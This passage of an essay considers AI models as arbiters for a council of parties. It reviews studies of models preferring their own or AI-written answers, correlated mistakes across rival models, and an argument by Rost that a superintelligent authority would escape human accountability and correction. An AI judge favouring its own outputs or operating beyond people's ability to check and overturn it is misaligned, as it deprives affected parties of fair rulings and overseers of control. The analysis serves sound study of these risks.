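Researchers have studied a simpler kind of partiality in much more detail: whether a model prefers its own answers. This matters because developers often use one model to grade the answers of others. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had three models compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. All three favoured their own more than the quality seemed to justify. The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Training two weaker models to do this, with only 500 examples, raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them.

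Walter Laurito and colleagues asked in 2025 whether models favour AI writing in general. In a design similar to studies of job discrimination, models chose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by an AI. For products that GPT-4 had described, models chose the AI's version almost nine times in ten, while human assistants chose it a little over a third of the time. The gap was smaller for papers and films, where the humans also leaned slightly towards the AI's version. The comparison is rough because there were only thirteen human assistants.

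Preferring one's own work is sometimes justified. A strong chess player who prefers her own moves to a beginner's is usually right. In another 2025 study, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested models on questions with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming problems. They found that much of capable models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Making models reason at length before they judged reduced this problem.

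The last result is awkward for an exclusion decision, which can't be checked against a known correct answer. The council couldn't tell whether an arbiter preferred an argument because it was good or because the arbiter would have written it.

The cause may be familiarity rather than anything like loyalty. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave higher scores to text that was easy for them to predict, even when they hadn't written it. If so, these experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI judge would give M more stars, but they are more relevant to B. A and C might use the arbiter's own model to write their submissions, while B's elders write theirs by hand in the language of an old scripture. This would put B at an unintended disadvantage. The council could reduce it by having one model restate all the submissions in the same style, as long as each party could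 correct the restatement of its own.

### Would several AI judges be independent?

The parties could try to reduce these biases by appointing several models from rival developers. Suppose five AI judges are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If shared training makes them all give the same answer in half of the cases, and their mistakes are independent in the other half, the figure falls to about 77%. If they always agree, it is 70%, the same as for a single judge.

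In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. Mistakes were more alike among models from the same developer, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

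We might expect this because rival companies train on much of the same text, copy one another's methods and sell to the same customers. Competition gives them a reason to expose each other's commercial bias, so an arbiter from one company might notice that another's model favoured its maker's products. But they have little reason to notice a bias that they all learned from the same text. As with A and C, rivalry protects the rivals from each other but may not protect B.

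Human judges share blind spots too, and nobody yet knows whether a panel of five models would share more of them than a panel of five lawyers. One compromise, modeled on the English mixed jury, would be to make the panel half human and half AI when M is a party, so that neither kind judged the other alone. This would work best if the two halves made different mistakes, which the council could check on cases with known answers. It would be much less useful if the human members relied on a chatbot for their opinions.

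### Could the losers check the ruling?

An arbiter far more intelligent than humans might avoid all these errors and still be a bad judge for humanity. Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. Citizens are supposed to understand the reasons for a decision, judge how well officials have done and notice when they abuse their power. Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent authority with limited powers: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. He finds structural failures on four of them.

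Rost thinks better institutions might solve two of these problems, how to keep the authority within its limits and how to make it resilient. The other two would need new political theory. People may be unable to follow the authority's reasons, and they would be permanently at the mercy of something they could not effectively challenge, even if it never mistreated them.

One reply is that we already trust experts whose reasoning we can't follow. A patient doesn't need to understand pharmacology if she can see that her doctor's patients usually recover. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended authority on similar grounds. But as Rost points out, this works only if people can judge the results for themselves. The patient knows whether she feels better, but if an arbiter excludes B because closed settlements would go badly over ten thousand years, nobody can check that decision, because the settlements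 will never exist.

Safeguards that normally back each other up might also fail together. If a court goes wrong today, journalists, appeal judges and legislators may each notice separately. Rost argues that with a superintelligent authority, all such checks would depend on the same human ability to understand what it was doing. The council could keep the power to dismiss its arbiter, but B would have to persuade A and C to overturn a ruling they liked and none of them could check.
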